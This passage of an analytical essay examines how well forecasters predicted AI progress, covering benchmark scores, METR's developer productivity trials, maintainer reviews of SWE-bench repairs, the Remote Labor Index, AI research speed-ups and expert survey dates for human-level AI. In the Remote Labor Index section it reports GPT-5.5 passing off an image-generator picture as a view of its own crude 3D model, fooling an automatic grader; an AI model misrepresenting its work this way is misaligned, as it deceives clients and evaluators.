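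Aaronson's statement concerned human-level AI and had no deadline, so it is only indirect evidence about benchmarks. But the same default would have produced low forecasts for MATH, and it is a good rule in many other subjects, including most of those in the 2022 tournament. He doubts that he could have done much better, because nobody has a theory of deep learning that predicts which abilities will appear at which scale. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, replied to the essay that in 2010 the accepted theory seemed to rule out such progress with any method in the foreseeable future, and that researchers had greatly overestimated how well they understood learning.

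### How hard a test looks to people

People often judge how long a test will remain hard for AI by imagining taking it themselves. Some respondents who explained their low forecasts for Cybench wrote only that they expected the hacking tasks to be hard, and did not extrapolate from existing scores. Epoch AI could not see how they turned that expectation into a number. The median respondent expected the score to rise from 35% to 62%, an increase of 1.1 in log-odds. It actually rose to 82%, an increase of 2.1.

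This is thin evidence, because few respondents gave reasons and not all of them gave this one. The 2016 survey provides a broader test. Its respondents put publishable theorems and the Putnam among the most distant milestones and laundry folding among the nearest, which is roughly how a person would rank their difficulty. They placed the mathematics too late and the laundry folding too early. The researchers' sense of difficulty was somewhat useful overall, but it failed most badly on tasks that are hard for people and have plenty of text to learn from and answers that are easy to check.

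Planned Obsolescence reports that by 2023 even Hofstadter, who had doubted the Winograd test in 2011, was describing his shock at seeing programs do "things that computers shouldn't be able to do". He had expected anything remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years.

### Which errors forecasters have corrected

The mistakes about curves and trends are the easiest to fix because they are partly arithmetic. Todd says he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had already overcorrected in her forecasts for 2025, which were somewhat too high on benchmarks but much too low on revenue. Prieto wrote in 2023 that he was about 80% confident the Metaculus crowd had been underestimating progress on benchmarks, but that its members had probably begun to adjust, as he had. The AI Digest respondents' results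 for 2025 fit that expectation.

Groups that follow AI less closely have corrected their forecasts less. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. Only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more by 2030. By Todd's figures, AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. These forecasters could learn from the published scores of earlier benchmarks, so a lack of data cannot be the main reason their forecasts were low.

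Computing power should now be easier to forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in the surge of 2023, and forecasters can build that rate into their estimates. Revenue has been harder to predict. Many AI Digest respondents assumed that the leading companies' revenue would grow two or three times in 2025, but it grew 4.8 times. Higher revenue can pay for more chips than the current trend implies, so underestimating revenue could still make benchmark forecasts too low.

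New methods will remain hard to forecast because past trends don't reveal them in advance. In 2022, Steinhardt estimated how often they arrive. He counted six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year, which implied an 18% chance of none in the next twelve months. He then listed possible improvements and guessed how much each would add. He expected only some to happen, but most did, and he forgot that new models would train on more data as well as being larger. He has since advised forecasters to leave room for gains they cannot name, including companies' unreported tricks. This helps them account for how often advances happen more than for how large they are. The AI Digest respondents who answered before o3 knew that new models were coming but still underestimated progress on FrontierMath.

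## Whether a benchmark beaten early means capability was underestimated

Many of the largest underestimates concern test scores, including the Hypermind crowd's forecast for MATH. Those forecasters did not necessarily underestimate what AI could usefully do. Someone in 2021 might have forecast low scores because they believed AI would be little help to programmers or mathematicians in 2025 and assumed that only a helpful system could score well. If only the assumption was wrong, they were mistaken about what the test required but right about how useful AI would be. Something like this happened with Winograd schemas, which machines learned to solve without acquiring common sense, in the view of the test's creators.

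### How a score can exceed ability

Language models learn from web pages, some of which may contain a test's questions and answers. A model can then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 38% reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks, which makes such leaks more likely. MATH, whose problems come from past competitions, is a benchmark of this kind. The 38% figure does not measure how much leaks have raised scores.

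Developers can also train a model for the kind of question in a benchmark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration it found since 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to check. Such training is legitimate and improves the skill being tested, just as practising integrals makes a student better at integrals, but the score shouldn't be treated as a sign of much broader ability.

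A benchmark may also lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what its name suggests. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78% defined the ability they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers checking the same benchmark agreed only moderately. One of the paper's examples is the AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

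Time horizons have a similar problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but it does not justify the low forecasts of 2026, because those concerned horizons of more than an hour.

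### METR's trial with software developers

The best-known evidence of a gap between scores and usefulness is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do on those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had to list the tasks first, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI.

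The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each and recorded their screens for most of the work. METR paid them $150 an hour. When the coin toss allowed AI, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR also described the experiment to economists and machine learning experts and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast.

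| Forecast or result | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown might have been very small, but AI almost certainly did not save as much time as forecasters expected. The machine learning experts predicted that tasks would take 0.62 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, nearly double the forecast.

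The developers were fairly good at estimating how long their tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between estimated and actual times. But they were wrong about how much AI helped, even after months of using it. METR considered this error a more robust finding than the slowdown.

With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

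- the developers expected too much of AI
- they already knew their projects very well
- the projects were large and complicated, with over a million lines of code on average
- the AI was unreliable
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about each project

Several of these causes would matter less to a newcomer or on a small new project, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to those cases. Other experiments had found that AI saved programmers a fifth to a half of their time on artificial tasks. But a forecaster who expected AI to give experts little help with familiar code in early 2025 was right, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

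The slowdown probably didn't last. In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less (METR 2026), though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true reductions were larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they wanted to use AI for. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. If the 18% is right, by late 2025 the returning developers were close to the 24% reduction that the first trial's developers had expected that spring, so the forecast may have been less than a year early.

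People's own estimates are much higher. In May 2026 METR published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures are somewhat doubtful, because respondents also said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial's participants were different people doing different work, but METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

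### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

SWE-bench Verified counts a software repair as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, have higher standards. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written repairs without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore scaled up the AI systems' approval rates by the factor that would raise the human rate to 100%.

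Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions averaged 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores. The maintainers rejected some repairs for poor style and others because the code broke something else or did not fix the fault.

The tests could also make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI points out that a project's tests can be too strict, because programmers write them to check one particular solution. METR looked for such cases and found one among the 27 tasks it checked, so this problem is much smaller than the overestimate.

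The comparison is slightly unfair to AI because the models had a single attempt, while a human programmer can respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults. The study also included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

Whether the gap was growing matters for judging forecasts. If useful ability rises as fast as the score but from a lower level, an early score still means that useful ability will arrive sooner than expected, though later than the score suggests. METR found that the approval rate rose about ten points a year more slowly than the test score, but the evidence was weak. When it counted only the models that held the record on release, the difference shrank to four points, with a standard error of 12. The study therefore shows that the benchmark overstated how useful AI was, but leaves open whether it also overstated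 the speed of improvement.

### Paid remote work

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark that is more like a job. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals had spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects and earned over $140,000. An AI agent attempts each project from the client's instructions, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's.

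When the benchmark came out in late 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects successfully. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though The Decoder gives 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the best model available now would probably score higher.

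These scores are very low compared with those on exams. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, close to the estimated level of experts, but that was a very poor guide to whether it could do experts' paid work. Still, the scores rose quickly. The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% is 2.0 in log-odds, almost as much as the 2.1 by which the Cybench hacking score rose in all of 2025, when it beat the forecasts. Some of the rise came from a better setup, in which a second agent criticised the work and the first revised it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for most other models.

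The Center for AI Safety's attempt to replace its human judges with an AI agent shows how an automatic grader can inflate scores. The AI judge matched the human judges' overall pass rate on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator, which it presented as a view of that model. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice this. The AI judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so its scores were still useful for comparing them.

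In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones. They concluded that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. The benchmark's results also give a reason not to apply software time horizons to other work. AI agents did no worse on the projects that had taken professionals longest, but they still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

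### New problems, open problems and paying customers

Leaked questions cannot explain a model's results on problems written after its training. AI systems reached gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and solved all 12 Putnam problems that December. Both competitions used new questions, and both results came years ahead of forecasts.

The open problems that AI solved in 2026, including the existence of a breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, had no known answers that could have leaked. They also avoid most doubts about validity, because proving an unsolved theorem is mathematicians' actual work, not just a sample of it like an exam. OpenAI certainly optimised its model for mathematics, and the model produced new mathematics as a result.

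Revenue that beat the forecasts is another sign of useful ability, since customers have little reason to pay for a model that can only pass exams. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, and that it gives American consumers $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay. But the developers in METR's study thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and people who believe that will keep paying. Revenue is therefore better evidence that people find AI useful than of how much work it saves them.

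### Measured speed-ups in AI research

If AI is speeding up AI research, that would be a practical effect, not just a benchmark score. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which was more than some specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

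The main public evidence for the doubling is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores and so is a poor answer to someone who doubts benchmarks. METR had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative before publication.

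Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the company's progress. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast, and she used a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumed that the two matter equally:

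Rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, improving methods *x* times as fast takes *x*² times as much labour, which here means four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power have equal weight. If labour counted for two thirds and computing power for one third, the exponent would be 1.5, and the range before the last adjustment would be about three to five. The staff's reports are not conclusive either, because METR's developers were very wrong about their own speed.

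More direct measurements are smaller. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had made each researcher more than twice as productive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that measured performance rather than people's impressions. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two models released in the same year, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the experiment covered only one task, whose result was easy to measure.

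In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents were helping its own researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but cautioned that overall progress would probably not rise as quickly. In a second instalment, it estimated that by October its agents were completing 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed at 75% of the work on the code that runs finished models.

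METR's tests gave public models a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours, but OpenAI's agents succeeded a little less than half the time on real tasks of two to four hours. The horizon on everyday research work may therefore be about a tenth of the benchmark figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success, with benchmark-based horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index instead of using METR's direct measurements, so his exact ratios are uncertain. Researchers also give agents vaguer instructions than benchmarks do. Even so, predictions of what AI will do at work should account for a gap of ten times or more.

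### Output and employment

AI has so far had little effect on national output and employment, as most forecasters expected. The Metaculus tournament crowd even slightly overestimated the economic indicators it forecast. American companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is about 0.06% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs, and companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

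A small effect on the economy is weak evidence that AI has low ability. AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it had saved a fifth of the time on each, it would have saved just over 1% of total working time, which would be hard to detect in national statistics. Someone who predicted little economic change by 2026 was right, but could have underestimated AI's ability and been right only because companies adopt new tools slowly.

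### Where early scores reflected ability

In mathematics, forecasters underestimated ability as well as scores. Within about four years of Minerva scoring 50% on MATH in 2022, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, decades earlier than most surveyed researchers had predicted. Minerva's score did not make it useful to mathematicians, so it would have been fair to dismiss the result at the time.

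AI scored well on programming benchmarks before it was useful in practice, perhaps by a year or so. In early 2025 it gave experienced programmers no measurable benefit, and maintainers would have rejected many AI-written fixes that passed the tests. Later evidence leans towards AI saving time, although nobody has measured this well. A forecaster who expected AI to be of little use to experienced programmers was right about early 2025 but is probably wrong about 2026.

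Tests of language and general knowledge were the most misleading about capability. AI systems solved Winograd schemas without common sense, and AI scored near expert level on MMLU years before it could complete even a sixth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. People who forecast low scores on those tests may well have had a sound view of what AI could do at work.

AI still does poorly at research that depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

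## Whether errors about narrow tasks can be set against failed dates for human-level AI

A system that can prove new theorems but can't design a useful test of other AI systems is not human-level AI. So none of the milestones that came early settles a forecast for human-level AI, and the dates Simon and Moravec gave for it still count as failed predictions. Anyone who wants to offset those failures with the early milestones has to explain why a wrong forecast about a mathematics exam is evidence about forecasts for human-level AI.

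Each record also tends to reveal only one kind of error. Human-level AI has not arrived, so the only forecasts of it that can be shown wrong are those whose dates have passed, and these were all too optimistic. A forecast of 2061 might be thirty years too late, but nobody can show this until human-level AI exists. Long-range forecasts about tasks reveal only excessive pessimism in their first few years, because the only ones that resolve that soon are those where the task was achieved early. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, Simon would still be wrong, but the main date from every researcher survey since 2016 would prove too pessimistic.

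Recent public predictions show a similar split. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five forecasts by September. It counted one as correct, a forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were about machines taking over work or surpassing people in general, including Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters as a whole.

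### Researchers' dates for human-level AI since 2016

The best-documented recent dates for human-level AI come from the surveys by Grace and colleagues. They asked separately about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and the full automation of labour, which means that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of automating all occupations |
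|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The title of AI Impacts' report on the December 2024 survey ends with "sooner than we thought", so researchers' predicted dates presumably moved earlier again.

All six forecasts in the table are unresolved. The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If 2027 ends without HLMI, they will not have made an error, because an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten.

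Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only about two years earlier. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) reported a preliminary estimate of 37 years until HLMI, eight fewer than in 2016, but six years had passed between the surveys. After ChatGPT appeared, the date moved 13 years earlier in about fifteen months.

The wording of the question made an even larger difference than ChatGPT. In 2023, respondents who named years put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Individuals differed even more. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers of those who had named years. The middle 70% of them gave dates from 2030 to 2073 (7 to 50 years ahead) as the point by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving.

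### Every task and every occupation

The researchers put the automation of all occupations 69 to 104 years after HLMI, even though the two look like nearly the same event. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found a median answer of 100 years among respondents asked when all occupations would have an even chance of being automatable.

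Nobody knows the reason for the gap. Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents also had to give estimates for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case first probably led people to give a later date.

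The 2023 survey included a third, less direct method, which asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 years forecast for all occupations.

Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He used the median of the researchers' probabilities instead of the average, a choice that has a large effect on the dates and in which he has little confidence. His other finding, that people report the HLMI date far more often than the date for occupations, is more secure. Someone who has heard only of 2047 therefore doesn't know that the same survey produced a later date for almost the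 same thing.

Simon's prediction that machines would do any work a man can do is closer to the occupations question, which today's researchers answer with dates about a century away. They may be wrong, but they aren't repeating Simon's mistake of expecting such machines soon.

### The revisions of 2026

Forecasters who follow AI closely give much earlier dates, and several moved them even earlier in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50% chance before 2029, sooner than his co-authors expected it. By November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that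 AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They used several methods to reach these dates. A straight line through the recent rate of progress gave the end of 2027, as did Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated. Extrapolating the speed-ups that staff reported gave the middle of 2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up, the median was February 2027. The agreement between these methods counts for less because they all rely heavily on data from Anthropic or on METR's assessment of the company. The group had also not worked out why its August model had been wrong.

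Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

In April and May 2026, before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all the useful non-physical work in their occupations, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists forecast whether, and when, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

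The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century. Including that chance moves the experts' median to about 2057, assuming a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the date by which they gave a 75% chance. Their forecast is about thirty years later than the AI Futures Project's, though it is for a different event.

The institute also repeated a question from 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their answer by a point or less.

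These revisions show that people changed their minds, but not that their earlier forecasts were wrong, because a person can change from a right answer to a wrong one. If HLMI arrives in 2061, the researchers surveyed in 2016 will have been exactly right and those surveyed in 2023 will have been 14 years too early. The AI Futures Project probably misjudged in August how fast research would be moving by November, but its new date for superhuman researchers is a separate forecast that could also be wrong.

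### One hundred unbiased forecasts

Many of the most strikingly pessimistic forecasts still had decades to go before their predicted dates when they were proved wrong. Such errors can accumulate even when forecasters have no bias.

Suppose people forecast 100 events and give each a median wait of 30 years. Suppose also that they are right: each event has the same chance of happening every year, about 2.3%, so that after 30 years it is as likely as not to have happened. The chance that an event has still not happened after *t* years is

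2^(−*t*/30)

After ten years, the probability that an event has not yet happened is 79%, so about 21 of the 100 events have happened, all at least twenty years before their median date.

| Years since the forecasts | Errors of pessimism | Errors of optimism | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0 | 79 |
| 20 | 37 | 0 | 63 |
| Just over 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The errors also look very large at first. Half of the 21 events happen within the first five years, so the median ratio of actual to forecast wait is about 0.16. This is worse than the ratio of 0.27 for the Putnam, even though the forecasters in the example made no mistake.

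The number of events that have happened is more informative than how early they came. After ten years, about 37 of the 100 events would have happened if they arrived twice as fast as people forecast, and about 11 if they arrived half as fast. A fair test therefore has to use the whole list, including the events still to come. By that test the 2016 survey shows no large bias, since respondents who gave probabilities expected AI to meet about 13 of the 32 milestones within ten years and it met at least 12.

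Forecasts of a score on a fixed date avoid the problem because they resolve on that date whether progress was fast or slow. Examples include the Hypermind forecasts for MATH and MMLU, the three benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament, and the AI Digest forecasts for the end of 2025. These are good evidence that forecasters were much too pessimistic about language models in 2021 and 2022, and that some groups had largely stopped underestimating scores by 2025. Christiano's odds on the Olympiad also avoid the problem because the deadline for his question passed in 2025.

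Events so far could show that the forecasts for the Putnam and the Millennium Prize problems were too cautious, but not that they were too optimistic. If no machine had matched the best Putnam entrants by now, the 2016 forecast of 2051 would still be open and nobody would be discussing it. The same applies to the 60% chance that the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave to AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

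The early success on the Putnam is only a modest surprise by itself. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and only four of the 32 milestones had a median date after 2030. If each of these four had an independent 5% chance, the chance of reaching at least one within ten years was 19%.

The Millennium problem gives a similar result. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 22 years and solve a Millennium problem in 27. AI solved one in 2.9 years, about 0.11 times the forecast. If the chance was the same every year, a median of 27 years implies about a 7% chance of a solution that soon. Six of the survey's 39 tasks had medians of more than ten years. If each had at least a 7% chance of being achieved as quickly, and they were independent,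 there was at least a 35% chance that this would happen for one or more of them.

In both surveys, though, AI also met the proving half of the theorem milestone well before the forecast date. Two early successes out of four or six are harder to attribute to chance than one would be. But the same advances in mathematical reasoning produced both, so they are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be.

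### The case for offsetting

The best argument for setting the two kinds of error against each other is that the same people made both kinds of forecast. The researchers who forecast HLMI for 2061 also predicted that machines would match the best Putnam entrants in 2051 and prove publishable theorems in about 2060. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it cannot arrive until they can do the last one. Anyone who gave a late date for HLMI because they thought mathematics would take that long no longer has that reason for it.

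In 2023 researchers predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2050, slightly later than their date of 2047 for HLMI. The two dates cannot both be right if proving a great theorem counts as a task that people do. Each respondent saw only a few of the questions, so probably nobody noticed the conflict. AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026, so this task can no longer delay HLMI.

Today's forecasters also have little in common with the earlier ones. The older record consists largely of a few dozen predictions that people volunteered, often founders of the field with their own programs to promote. The recent surveys cover thousands of researchers, most of whom had no particular wish to make a prediction. Michie's 1972 poll, the only comparable early survey, offers little evidence that ordinary researchers give dates that are too early.

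Todd draws the broadest lesson from recent errors. In 2025 he argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype. He now thinks he underestimated the rate of progress. He had argued that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and better software around the models would all keep producing gains until 2028, and so far they have. He had also suggested that the next leap after 2026 might bring problem-solving beyond human level, and he thinks AI has arguably already reached that level in mathematics.

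Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, and nearly all of it concerns software and the companies that sell it. His evidence therefore supports earlier dates for AI that does computer-based work more strongly than earlier dates for HLMI.

Cotra and Piper concluded, more cautiously, that the forecasting errors about language models in 2022 and 2023 meant more surprises might lie ahead. Cotra had already changed her long-range forecast. In 2020 she thought AI that transforms the world economy had an even chance of arriving by about 2050, and two years later she moved that date to about 2040.

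Repeated revisions of this kind support another argument for offsetting. If someone gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 but expects to say 40% next year, they already have a reason to say 40% today. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If a forecaster's dates keep moving earlier, they are probably reacting too little to new evidence, and their current date is probably still too late.

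This reasoning is correct, but the revisions are less consistent than it requires. The HLMI date moved earlier in 2022, 2023 and presumably 2024. Three moves would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, and the first was only one year. Before 2016, the dates appeared to move later. Müller and Bostrom found a median of 2040 across the four groups they surveyed in 2012 and 2013, and 2050 among the most cited researchers. But their definition was easier to meet, because a machine only had to do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

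Most of these comparisons also involve different people each time. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by resurveying people who had answered in 2016. The group's combined HLMI date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Kokotajlo also moved his date later during 2025, before moving it earlier in 2026.

However, forecasters can change their minds substantially even when their median date stays the same. If an event has a constant chance of happening each year, its median date should move later as years pass without it. Researchers surveyed in 2022 should therefore have said about 2067 if they had seen no reason for encouragement since 2016, but they said 2060. Expectations in the surveys thus shifted towards earlier dates more than the table suggests. This gives the argument from revisions some force, though not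 enough to show how much too late the current dates are.

### The case against offsetting

The recent errors are numerous, but they may have very few causes. Better language models, trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, account for the errors about MATH, the Olympiad, the Putnam and Navier–Stokes. ChatGPT alone met five of the survey milestones. Forecasters may have made one large mistake, underestimating how far this method would go, and repeated it in dozens of forecasts. One mistake would be weaker evidence than dozens of independent ones that the same people are wrong about abilities the method has not yet produced.

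Forecasters' short-run accuracy may also have little to do with their long-run beliefs. In the 2022 tournament, it had little relation to their estimates of risk. This applies to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts. Marcus was wrong to dismiss Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, but it doesn't follow that he is wrong to doubt that human-level AI is near. That conclusion assumes that errors about narrow tasks carry over to forecasts of general AI, which is the point in dispute.

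Another objection concerns the step from tasks to whole jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and collected over 60,000 judgments of the results from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person about 90 minutes, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 the best models will complete most such tasks to a barely sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time.

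Those figures don't mean that jobs are close to full automation, because a job contains many tasks that depend on one another. If a project takes 20 steps and every step has to succeed, a success rate of 97% per step gives a 54% chance of finishing it, and 88% gives about 8%. This calculation somewhat understates AI's chances, because a system can often notice a mistake and try again. But it also leaves out work that isn't text, and the workers judged only whether the results were good enough to use.

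Mertens and colleagues also found that progress was broad and steady, with little sign of AI suddenly mastering one narrow group of tasks while others did not improve. This favours offsetting, because if abilities rise together, a surprise about one is evidence about the others. But the broad rise was much slower than the rise on benchmarks. The increase from 60% to 70% was 0.44 in log-odds over 15 months, whereas the score on the Cybench hacking test rose by 2.1 in a year. Someone who corrected their forecast for ordinary office work by the size of the benchmark errors would probably have overcorrected.

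Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare the development of AI to a ladder on which each rung makes it easier to get a computer to do something new. After building the first programmable machines, researchers felt that general AI was close, and the Dartmouth scientists hoped for major progress in a summer. The one step that seems to remain today may also turn out to be several. They add that scores on tests such as the bar exam exaggerate AI's usefulness, because a lawyer's daily work isn't answering exam questions.

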